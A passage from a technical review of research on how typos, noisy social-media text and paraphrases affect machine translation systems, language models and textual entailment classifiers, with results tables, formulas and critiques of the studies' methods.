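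| Source language | Words misspelt | Trained on clean text | Trained with noise | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| German | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| German | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

Training on misspelt text lowered scores on clean text by only 0.67 points in German and 0.39 in Czech, and raised them slightly in French. When only 2.4% of the German words were misspelt, the training helped only a little. French and Czech probably benefited less because many of their recorded errors are wrong verb forms, homophones or endings, which random letter changes seldom produce.

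Karpukhin and colleagues trained some German systems with only one kind of error, and others with every kind except one, to find out which errors mattered. The score was 12.49 with no errors in training and 23.34 with all four kinds.

| Kind of error | Only this kind | All kinds except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
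| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Leaving out deletions removes more than three quarters of the gain. This largely reconciles the two papers, since Belinkov and Bisk neither deleted nor inserted letters. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the filters to handle letters in unexpected places. Deletions also resemble many of the human errors. Besides the 32% that Belinkov and Bisk counted as omissions, several of their phonetic errors, including "Trozdem", are words with a letter missing.

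Misspelling fewer of the training words probably helped too. Karpukhin and colleagues' score on natural errors rose by 1.55 points when they trained with swaps alone in 10% of words. Belinkov and Bisk trained with swaps in every word of four or more letters, and their score fell by 0.65. The two teams also used different networks, and neither tested the effects of these differences separately.

Noise training did not help with Michel and Neubig's Reddit comments, where misspellings are only a small part of the difficulty. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. Altering a few letters in the training text will not teach a model conventions such as shortening "catholique" to "catho".

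The method also works on more recent language models, which predict the next unit of a text. Tao and colleagues trained several such models further on noisy text, then measured how far replacing 10% of the characters shifted each model's predictions. On their scale, where 0 means identical predictions and about 0.69 means entirely different ones, the average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.17. On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, one 7-billion-parameter model gained 5% in accuracy when 10% of the characters were wrong and 19% when 30% were wrong. Its accuracy on clean text did not change.

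### Changing the units

A different remedy is to vary how words are split during training, without misspelling anything. Provilkov and colleagues' method, BPE-dropout, runs the usual merging procedure but randomly skips each possible merge, typically with 10% probability. The word "unrelated", normally a single unit, may become "un", "rel" and "ated" on one pass through the training text and "un", "relat" and "ed" on another. The network therefore trains on fragments that would otherwise be rare. After this training, the nearest neighbours of "withdra" were words like "withdrawal" and "withdrew". At test time the system splits words in the standard way.

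Provilkov and colleagues tested BPE-dropout on text in which each word had a 10% chance of losing, gaining or changing a letter. In German-to-English translation, it raised the score on misspelt text from 29.71 to 32.03. It also raised the score on clean text from 32.69 to 34.19, so only part of the gain is protection against typos. The gap between the clean and misspelt scores shrank from 2.98 points to 2.16. Across their four tests, the gap shrank by 28% to 44%.

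Those gaps are smaller than the earlier experiments with natural errors suggest. With 10% of words misspelt, the loss of about three points is roughly half what Passban and colleagues measured with subword units, possibly because the two teams produced their errors differently. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that random segmentation makes translation more robust, but systems trained with BPE-dropout still lost 10% and 16% of their BLEU score in two tests with misspelt text.

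Another option is a byte-level model, which has no learned units. It reads the individual bytes in which a computer stores text, so a wrong letter in English changes only one unit. Altıntaş and colleagues tested how much this helps by training 14 language models that differed only in how they split text. Each had about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion units of text in five languages. They tested the models on correct and altered versions of easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is. They reported the relative drop in accuracy, which is the drop divided by the accuracy on the original questions.

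Noise such as typos, missing spaces and scanning errors reduced the byte-level model's accuracy by 14% in English and 18% in the other languages, a modest advantage over the averages of 15% and 21% for all 14 models. The model with the smallest drop in English, 10%, used subword units from the program TokenMonster, which limits how many ways the same word can appear as units. That model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions.

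Splitting text into bytes makes sequences much longer, so 100 billion units covered about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model that used Google's Gemma-2 units. The byte-level model answered 80% of the unaltered questions correctly, compared with an average of 84%.

Tao and colleagues found a larger advantage for reading single characters. They trained four networks in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are, then replaced 10% of all characters at random. CANINE, which reads characters, kept 70% of its clean-text score, while the three networks with subword units kept 49% to 55%. This noise damages about four in ten five-letter words, so the result depends more on how a network splits damaged words than it would with lighter noise. But reading characters is not enough to make a system robust, since char2char collapsed on keyboard typos.

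Changing the units also cannot fix errors that produce another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models got it wrong, even though both words are familiar units.

A more radical proposal is to draw the text as an image and have the network read the pixels. This should help most with letters that look alike. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced Latin letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "a", accuracy fell by an average of 11%. A network that reads pixels would receive practically the same image after the replacement. It should help less with an omitted letter, because the omission shifts everything after it.

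### How language models recover misspelt words

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that language models cope well with correctly spelt text split into non-standard units, such as "cat" as "c" and "at". Broken units therefore cannot be the whole reason that misspelt words cause trouble.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, examined how models do this internally. They split words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one unit into two to five pieces. For example, "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the last piece's vector with the vectors of all the units in the vocabulary. By layer 15 of 32, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases.

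They then repeated the test with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. At the best layer, the closest match was the correctly spelt word in about 40% of cases. The correct word was the closest match in at least one layer for 66% of the misspelt words, compared with 93% of the words that were split but correctly spelt. Wrong letters therefore cause considerable trouble beyond that caused by the unusual split. The test is strict, though, because a model might recover a word's meaning without producing a vector that lies closest to that word's own.

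Kaplan and colleagues also examined how the model assembles words that are always split into several units. In the first two layers, the last unit draws heavily on the units before it. Later layers then add information about the whole word, which the model apparently stores in its weights. To do this, the model must have learned which units belong to which word, and web text contains many examples to learn from. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a common typo such as "teh" can occur so often in web text that it becomes a unit of its own. The translation systems of 2017 had far less opportunity to learn this way, and charCNN was trained only on transcripts of talks.

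In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) searched for the parts of a model that repair typos. They asked models to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random character into the most important word, which might turn "young" into "youneg". With one such typo, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) still answered 86% correctly, and the largest (27 billion) answered 95% correctly.

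Tsuji and colleagues compared each neuron's activity on the misspelling, split into "you" and "neg", with its activity on the correct word "young", both whole and split into "y" and "oung". A neuron is a single computing element inside the model. They called the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to the misspelling "typo neurons". All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models combine information from the wider context.

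Switching off these neurons in the smallest Gemma model lowered its accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%. Switching off the same number of random neurons did no harm. Without the typo neurons, accuracy on correctly spelt definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons are not a separate spelling corrector. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that they also help to process ordinary grammar and word forms, but concede that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo merely disturbs.

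## How well do current models handle typos?

Current models handle typos far better than the translation systems of 2017 did, but typos still lower their scores. Small open models of 2025 lose almost nothing on textual entailment with one typo per ten words, but much more on arithmetic problems. Controlled tests of translation from misspelt text have covered only GPT-3.5 and open models with up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

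### Older and newer translation systems under the same noise

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares four kinds of translation system. The OPUS models are small Transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on sentence pairs in 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained further for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

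Peters and Martins put one error into 10% to 100% of the words in each test. The error was a swap, a missing letter, a doubled letter or a letter from an adjacent key. They scored the output with COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality from the source, the translation and a reference. Because COMET compares meaning more than wording, its points are not comparable with the BLEU losses of the earlier studies. For each system and kind of error they then fitted a straight line,

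$$\Delta(p) \approx \beta p$$

where $p$ is the share of words with an error and $\Delta$ the change in the COMET score. The slope $\beta$ estimates the change if every word contained an error. These are the losses for German-to-English translation:

| System | Clean score | Swap | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Adjacent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | 65.80 | 54.17 | 35.17 | 64.46 |
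| NLLB | 89.31 | 18.20 | 16.51 | 4.02 | 20.17 |
| Tower | 89.62 | 28.54 | 19.34 | 4.13 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | 4.36 | 6.55 | 1.36 | 9.17 |

The systems score within 1.4 points of each other on clean text. When every word contains a swap, the estimated gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 is more than 60 points.

The slopes are less informative about ordinary typing because they depend mostly on tests with many errors. A line fitted through zero gives each measurement a weight proportional to $p^2$. With noise levels ten percentage points apart, the tests in which at least half of the words have errors account for 92% of the total weight, and the 10% test for 0.3%. If the decline is linear, swaps in 10% of words would lower OPUS's score by about 6.6 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.4.

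Why the newer systems were more robust is unclear. None of the open ones used a technique designed for that purpose. Size and training on many languages don't seem to explain it, since M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, got worse by nearly as much as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion version of NLLB did almost as well as the 3.3-billion one. The splitting of words doesn't explain it either. Typos on adjacent keys raised the average number of subword units per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5, yet GPT-3.5's translations got only slightly worse. GPT-3.5 had probably learned to recover words from such pieces, as later studies of language models' internal layers suggest, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data or design.

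NLLB's translations can stay fluent as their quality falls, a weakness that its scores don't show. This happened in French-to-English translation as more letters were swapped, and a reader of the English would have had little warning that the translations were getting worse.

### Errors that people made

The noise in these tests was synthetic, so Peters and Martins also used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, paired with versions cleaned up by hand. Between 7% and 9% of the words in the English, German and Spanish posts were non-standard. Because the collection has no reference translations, they had each system translate both versions of a post and used a second network to score both translations against the clean post. From English to German, the original spelling lowered estimated quality by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15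 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had the smallest loss in all four translation directions, between 0.72 and 1.32 points. The posts contain abbreviations and slang spellings as well as typos, so these figures don't measure the effect of typos alone.

The four systems ranked in the same order on Michel and Neubig's Reddit comments, but their scores were much closer together. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.51 COMET points and GPT-3.5 scored 81.33. The narrower gaps are not surprising, because the comments contain few misspellings.

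Correcting spelling before translation helps newer systems less. Peters and Martins tried JamSpell, a fast conventional checker, and a neural corrector with 1.2 billion parameters. When at least half of the English words had synthetic errors, the neural corrector could raise the score of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 points, but GPT-3.5's translations became slightly worse. On the Reddit comments, both correctors lowered every system's score by at least a point. The neural corrector improved 29% of Tower's translations and harmed 35%, presumably because it changed many words that were already correct.

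### Typos generated from keyboard layouts

The most extensive recent test is MulTypo, a program that generates typos in twelve languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, based it on research into how people type. The user sets a typo rate, which is the number of typos divided by the number of words. For each typo, the program does the following:

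1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter one. Numbers, in digits or in words, are exempt.
2. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between. In "ideas", the final "s" has a one-in-three chance.
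3. It picks an operation: replacing, deleting or swapping a letter (28.25% each) or inserting one (15.25%).

A replacement or inserted letter must come from the key directly to the left or right on that language's keyboard. The program swaps two adjacent letters in a word only if a touch typist would type them with different hands. "Furiously" can become "furioulsy" because the left hand types "s" and the right hand types "l". After each typo, the program halves that word's weight when choosing where to put the next one, which spreads the errors over the text but still allows two in one word.

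Zhao and colleagues asked people whether MulTypo's typos looked natural. Each participant saw 30 sentences, half from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard. In English, participants judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, against 4.8 of the others. In German the figures were 8.9 and 5.3. The paper lists ratings for twelve languages, and MulTypo did significantly better in all but Arabic, though the paper describes recruiting participants for only seven. The ratings show that MulTypo is more natural than a crude method, but not how close it comes to human typing, because participants saw no sentences with typos that people had really made. MulTypo leaves out phonetic misspellings such as "Trozdem" and errors peculiar to phones and autocorrect.

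The keyboard rules affect the results. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with the cruder typos than with MulTypo's. The difference was significant at every typo rate on arithmetic, only at the highest rate on translation, and at no rate on entailment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained human typos similar to MulTypo's.

The main experiment covered 18 open models from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Each family had three sizes, from 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each size had a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The typo rates were 10%, 40% and 70%. Typos appeared in the test material, including the three worked examples before each question, but not in the instructions.

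### Translation into English and out of it

To test translation, Zhao and colleagues used 500 sentences from the FLORES-200 test set for each direction between English and the other languages. All three model families lost quality as the typo rate rose, but they lost less when translating from English than into it. The paper gives the scores for each direction only in graphs, where the difference is most noticeable for languages such as Armenian and Georgian.

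The typos are always in the source text, so a model translating from English has to handle misspelt English, while one translating into English has to handle misspelt Georgian. The model's training data probably contained more text, and more typos, in English than in any other language. Zhao and colleagues give roughly this explanation for the difference. A low starting score may also contribute, because a small model that translates badly into Georgian has less quality to lose.

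The slopes that Peters and Martins measured allow a check on this explanation. These are the estimated losses with a swap in every word, averaged over German, French, Portuguese and Korean:

| System | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 73.0 | 61.5 |
| NLLB | 21.2 | 20.5 |
| Tower | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.2 | 9.5 |

Only the two language models do worse with misspelt foreign text than with misspelt English. OPUS and NLLB were trained on sentence pairs, and a system trained on one pair of languages gets equal numbers of sentences in each. A general language model is usually trained on far more English than any other language. This pattern supports an explanation based on the mix of languages in the training text, although most of GPT-3.5's difference comes from Korean, where it lost 20.9 points.

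Zhao and colleagues also compare languages across all their tasks and conclude that English is consistently among the most robust, but their figures are less clear. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen's average score fell by 5.6% in English, but by only 3.3% in French and 4.7% in Russian. Gemma's English score rose by 2.0%. Typos are unlikely to make text easier to understand, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. Gemma's score did not fall in Greek but fell by 10.6% in Bengali. However, the languages had different sets of tasks, which alone could make Greek look robust and Bengali fragile. Greek had no arithmetic problems, which are the most sensitive to typos, and Bengali had no entailment pairs, which are the least sensitive.

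### Entailment and arithmetic

The entailment pairs came from XNLI, a multilingual test with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Qwen's accuracy barely changed at a 10% typo rate. Even OLMo, whose training text was mainly English, lost less than ten percentage points at a 70% rate.

On MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems in several languages, Qwen's accuracy fell by about a third, from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a 70% typo rate, even though MulTypo left all the numbers intact. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than they disrupt classification.

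That may well be true, but the two tests differ in other ways that would produce the same result. An entailment model that scores 60% on clean pairs loses only 27 points if typos reduce it to guessing among the three labels, whereas an arithmetic score can fall to zero. Longer texts also get more typos at the same rate. At 10%, a 20-word sentence pair gets two typos and a 50-word arithmetic problem gets five. One garbled word can make an arithmetic answer wrong, while an entailment verdict often depends on a few words that the typos may miss.

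Stable accuracy on XNLI also doesn't mean that the verdicts stayed the same, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often predictions changed. Their result is reassuring for someone who needs a certain overall accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that Qwen treats a misspelt sentence as equivalent to the correct one.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Among the instruction-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues tested, larger ones were clearly more robust to typos. With a 10% typo rate, Gemma's average score over all tasks and languages fell by 9.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model, 5.7% in the 4-billion one and 3.7% in the 12-billion one. OLMo's loss shrank with size from 9.5% to under 5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude in their section on size that larger models are more robust, although they state in their introduction that size does not guarantee robustness.

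Both statements can be defended, because the first holds for the points lost and the second for the share of the score lost. Gemma's average scores were roughly 21, 49 and 59, so it lost between two and three points at every size. The share is the better measure of how much of a model's good work typos will spoil. If anything, it understates the damage to small models, since some of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses, and typos don't make a guess less likely to be right.

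This also fits with the difference between M2M and NLLB. Within a family of similarly trained models, the larger ones lose less performance to typos, but models of the same size can differ greatly if they were trained differently.

The effect of instruction tuning is harder to judge. Tuned models scored higher than base models with and without typos, but at typo rates of 10% and 40% they often lost as many points or more. The tuned Gemma models, for instance, fell from about 48% to 33% on arithmetic at the 40% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues infer that tuning may make models more brittle. But because the tuned models started with higher scores, an equal loss in points would be a smaller share of their score. Either way, tuning does not eliminate the losses. The loss was also nearly the same whether the models were given five worked examples or none.

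### Commercial systems and text from social media

Zhao and colleagues published the final version of their study in July 2026, but their largest model has 13 billion parameters, and they tested no commercial system. No study with comparable controls appears to have tested the flagship models of 2025 and 2026, or the current versions of Google Translate and DeepL, on misspelt source text. The existing evidence on newer commercial systems concerns related problems.

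In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) put errors into the instruction, as in "Tranzlate dhiss", but left the text to be translated unchanged. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Spelling errors did more harm than clumsy phrasing or an informal style. They mostly made the models follow the instruction less well, for example by adding unnecessary text or answering in the wrong language, and had less effect on the quality of the translations themselves. The choice between several correctly spelt instructions mattered more than most realistic errors. With one short instruction, realistic misspellings had no measurable relation to translation quality.

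Other studies use informal text without isolating the typos, so a system could do well in them and still handle swapped letters badly. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the WMT conference's yearly translation competition, which included text from social media. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) notes that large language models beat Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex on every task, and that Gemini 2.5 won most often in the human evaluation. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) found that Google Translate preserved the meaning of slang well but lost the informal tone, that NLLB did poorly, and that larger open language models did better than smaller ones.

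Researchers have suitable material for a better test. In *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) combined real noisy sentences with cleaned versions and professional translations into five languages. Peters and Martins had wanted a collection like this but knew of none. The sentences come from English Reddit comments chosen for their unusual spelling and style. In *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, Bawden and Sagot (2025) corrected the collection, labelled the kinds of non-standard language in more detail and tested the systems from the 2025 competition on it. A system's overall score on the collection does not measure its handling of typos, because the comments also contain other kinds of non-standard language, such as acronyms and words with the vowels left out. Researchers could measure the handling of typos by comparing each system's translations of the original and cleaned comments for the misspelt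 passages alone.

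## Do paraphrases change the verdicts of textual entailment systems?

Paraphrases change the verdicts of textual entailment systems on a minority of sentence pairs. Iyyer and colleagues tried ten automatic paraphrases per pair on a fairly simple network, and at least one caused an error on 33.8% of the pairs. Verma and colleagues tested newer models with a single human-checked paraphrase per pair, and BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed 8% to 10% of their verdicts. It is unclear whether anyone has published a similar entailment test on the flagship models of 2025 and 2026. On other text tasks, GPT-5 and other recent models still answer some reworded questions differently.

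### Rewriting a sentence to fit a template

To train a paraphrase network that follows a requested structure, Iyyer and colleagues needed to know the grammatical structure of both sentences in each back-translated pair. They had millions of pairs, too many to label by hand, so they used a parser, a program that works out this structure. The parser represents "She drove home." as `(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`, a sentence (S) made up of a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop, with smaller parts nested inside the phrases.

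During training, the network received one sentence of a pair and the parse of the other, and learned to produce that other sentence. It has an encoder and a decoder, like the translation systems of the time. Before choosing word $t$, the decoder updates its internal state:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\ a_t;\ z_t])$$

An LSTM is a network that carries a running summary from one word to the next. Here $w_{t-1}$ is the vector of the previous word, $a_t$ is a weighted mix of the vectors for the input sentence, and $z_t$ is a weighted mix of the vectors for the target parse. $z_t$ is the only addition to an ordinary decoder.

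Writing out a full parse for every desired paraphrase would be tedious, so users specify only a template, which is the top two levels of a parse. Paraphrasing then takes four steps:

1. The user supplies a sentence and a template, for example "subordinate clause, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase".
2. A second network predicts a full parse from the template and the parse of the input sentence.
3. The paraphrase network writes a sentence to fit the predicted parse.
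4. A filter discards the result if it shares too few word sequences with the original or if a separate model rates their meanings as too different.

The second network is necessary because the paraphrase network often lost the meaning when it received only a template, and produced short, formulaic sentences.

The template in step 1 turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". A template that doesn't suit the sentence can ruin its meaning, as when another one turned the same input into "look at the time the thief comes".

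Iyyer and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 100 filtered outputs from their new paraphrase network. The workers judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. Plain back-translation did about equally well, with 17.7% of its outputs judged not to be paraphrases. The network therefore gave more control over sentence structure with little loss of quality, although only 51.6% of its outputs matched the requested template exactly.

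### The entailment test on SICK

For textual entailment, Iyyer and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM, which processes each sentence in both directions. They chose it because it was simple and had worked well on many problems. They used the SICK dataset, which consists almost entirely of short, simple sentences, and reworded only the first sentence of each pair, using ten templates drawn at random from the twenty most frequent. For comparison, they took the ten most probable outputs of a system that translated the sentence into Czech and back.

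| | Back-translation | Template paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Examples broken by at least one of ten paraphrases | 20.4% | 33.8% |
| Failing paraphrases for which workers chose the original label | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| Examples broken after training on paraphrases | 11.2% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered pairs after this training (82.1% before) | 82.0% | 82.7% |

Some of these failures occur because the paraphrase changed the correct label. In 22.3% of the judgments on failing template paraphrases, workers did not choose the original label. If each broken example had only one failing paraphrase, removing the doubtful paraphrases would leave about 26% of examples broken by template paraphrases and 17% by back-translation. The true figures are probably higher, because an example with several failing paraphrases stays broken if any one of them is valid.

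Structural changes thus caused more failures than back-translation, which mostly replaces words. Iyyer and colleagues still found it alarming that even simple word substitutions broke so many examples, although this figure also counts an example as broken if any one of ten attempts broke it.

Adding paraphrases of the training sentences to the training data (data augmentation) removed about 40% of the failures without lowering accuracy on the original pairs. But the training paraphrases used the same templates as the test. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows protection only against those structures, and that others might still cause errors.

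### One checked paraphrase per pair

PaRTE, Verma and colleagues' test set, measures something closer to everyday rewording. They started with 2,400 premise-hypothesis pairs from three early entailment competitions, each labeled "entailed" or "not entailed". They used a program to generate three paraphrases of every premise and every hypothesis, 14,400 sentences in all. They then removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449, and crowd workers accepted 1,350 of these as grammatical and similar in meaning.

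Even a good paraphrase can shift the meaning just enough to alter what follows from it. Verma and colleagues found this in 52 of the pairs they had assembled, and removed them. The final set has 1,126 pairs, of which 402 have a new premise, 602 a new hypothesis and 122 both. This is one of the examples they give:

| | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Premise, first part | The cost of security when world leaders gather near Auchterarder | The cost of security when world leaders meet for the G8 summit |
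| Premise, second part | for next year's G8 summit, is expected to top $150 million. | near Auchterarder next year will top $150 million. |
| Hypothesis, first part | More than $150 million will be probably spent | At the G8 summit next year more than $150 million |
| Hypothesis, second part | for security at next year's G8 summit. | will likely be spent on security at the event. |

The new premise leaves out "is expected to", which turns a forecast into a flat statement, but the hypothesis follows from either version. A robust system should give the same verdict for all four combinations of premise and hypothesis.

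Verma and colleagues tested five systems. Four had learned the task from MNLI, a large entailment corpus. One of these averages the vectors of a sentence's words, ignoring their order, and another is a bidirectional LSTM. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, are Transformers that had first learned from large amounts of general text. The fifth system, GPT-3, is a large language model from OpenAI and received only an instruction.

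| System | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, paraphrased pairs | Prediction change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 53.99% | 54.70% | 15.27% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 51.59% | 51.24% | 16.69% |
| BERT | 72.11% | 72.55% | 9.50% |
| RoBERTa | 83.83% | 82.59% | 7.99% |
| GPT-3 | 80.90% | 79.12% | 10.12% |

Accuracy barely changes in any row, because gains and losses nearly cancel. The first two systems do little better than guessing, so their change rates are weak evidence of how a competent system responds to paraphrases. Among the other three, higher accuracy did not always mean fewer changes. GPT-3 was almost nine points more accurate than BERT but changed its verdict slightly more often.

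All five systems changed more verdicts when both sentences were reworded than when only one was. The difference was 4.97 percentage points for BERT, 4.83 for RoBERTa and 3.55 for GPT-3. Only 122 pairs have two paraphrases, so chance could account for a difference of this size in a single system. The agreement between the systems makes a real effect more likely, but they were all tested on the same 122 pairs, so their results are not independent.

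Paraphrasing changed 5.5% of RoBERTa's correct verdicts and 20.88% of its incorrect ones, so it lost about 52 correct verdicts and gained about 38. Incorrect verdicts probably changed more often because they are often close calls, which a small change in the input can reverse. Verma and colleagues suggest examining the models' confidence but did not do so.

The fairest comparison with the 33.8% from SICK is the 5.5%, since both figures concern correct verdicts that became wrong. Several differences contribute to this large gap. RoBERTa is a much stronger system, it had to handle one paraphrase instead of ten, and people had removed the faulty paraphrases. The two studies cannot show how much each difference contributed.

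### How many errors depend on the wording

If rewording can turn wrong verdicts into right ones, some of a system's errors must come from the phrasing of the problem and not from its difficulty. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, proposed a way to estimate this share. Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a system is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If $\theta$ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the system gets right, then

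$$P_C = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] + \mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all problems. Take two systems that are both right 80% of the time. One gets every paraphrase right on 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest. Its $\theta$ is always 1 or 0, so $P_C$ is 1, and wording plays no part in its errors. The other gets 80% of the paraphrases right on every single problem. Its $P_C$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, the lowest value possible at that accuracy, and all its errors depend on the wording.

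An ordinary test set has only one phrasing of each problem, so it cannot distinguish these systems. Srikanth and colleagues therefore built ParaNLU, which has 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems, written by crowd workers and checked by one of the researchers. The problems are variants of entailment with two possible answers. In three quarters of them, the system must decide whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. For example, a woman throws a bowling ball, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the new information is that the ball falls in the gutter first. In the other quarter, the system must choose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

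The paraphrases are looser than those in PaRTE. "The man got a discount" may become "The man saved 10% with a coupon", which adds a detail but supports the same conclusion.

The first two columns below are the scores on problems from the SNLI corpus, adjusted for the unusually high share of hard problems in ParaNLU. The other two columns are calculated from these. A system is as likely to be right on the first paraphrase and wrong on the second as the reverse, so each outcome has probability $(1-P_C)/2$. Dividing this by the accuracy gives the chance that a right answer turns wrong under another wording, and dividing it by the error rate gives the chance that a wrong answer turns right.

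| System | Accuracy on paraphrases | $P_C$ | Right answers that turn wrong | Wrong answers that turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 52.6% | 80.9% | 18% | 20% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 6% | 32% |
| GPT-3 (Curie, a smaller version) | 51.3% | 88.0% | 12% | 12% |

Paraphrasing turned 6% of RoBERTa's right answers wrong here, close to the 5.5% in PaRTE. Rewording the problems would correct nearly a third of its errors, but the total would fall by less than that because the same rewording would introduce new errors elsewhere.

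The GPT-3 row shows why Srikanth and colleagues recommend reporting consistency together with accuracy. This version of GPT-3 was about as consistent as RoBERTa but hardly more accurate than random guessing. On the problems with two explanations, the system based on word counts was 100% consistent but only 52.4% accurate. None of the systems combined high accuracy with high consistency.

Srikanth and colleagues also compared the human paraphrases with 7,295 written by programs. RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic paraphrases in three of the four groups of problems. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, partly because the workers saw the whole problem while the programs saw only the sentence to reword. PaRTE uses automatic paraphrases, so it may underestimate the effect of rewording by people.

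Reliance on telltale words from the training data, which a paraphrase can remove, does not fully explain why systems are inconsistent. To test this explanation, Srikanth and colleagues trained a model on the new information alone, without the hypothesis it was supposed to affect. Where that model succeeds, the wording probably reveals the answer. But RoBERTa was also inconsistent on problems where that model failed, with a $P_C$ between 84.0% and 93.5%.

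The amount of general text a model was trained on had a clearer effect. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between one million and about 30 billion subword units of such text, before any training on the task. Consistency rose with every increase, most steeply up to 100 million. Training on the task itself raised accuracy but lowered consistency. With at most 5% of the task's training examples, the model gave the same answer to every problem, which made it perfectly consistent but useless. It became less consistent as it learned to distinguish between problems.

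### Large language models on altered entailment pairs

The recent test closest to these is *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025), which replaces a word that the premise and hypothesis share with another word that fits both. For example, if both sentences mention a girl, both might mention some other person instead. The new sentences aren't paraphrases, because their meaning changes, but the relation between them stays the same. The test covered many systems trained specifically for entailment and two general language models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

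The systems' accuracy on individual variants was close to their accuracy on the original pairs. Zgreabăn and colleagues then used a stricter score, which counts a pair as solved only if the system gets at least a certain share of its variants right. For most systems, this score equalled the accuracy on the original pairs when the required share was around 50%, and the researchers conclude that the systems generalise poorly.

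This 50% is weaker evidence than it seems. If $\theta$ is again the share of a pair's variants that a system gets right, and $S(t)$ is the share of pairs with $\theta$ of at least $t$, the average accuracy on variants is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \int_0^1 S(t)\,dt$$

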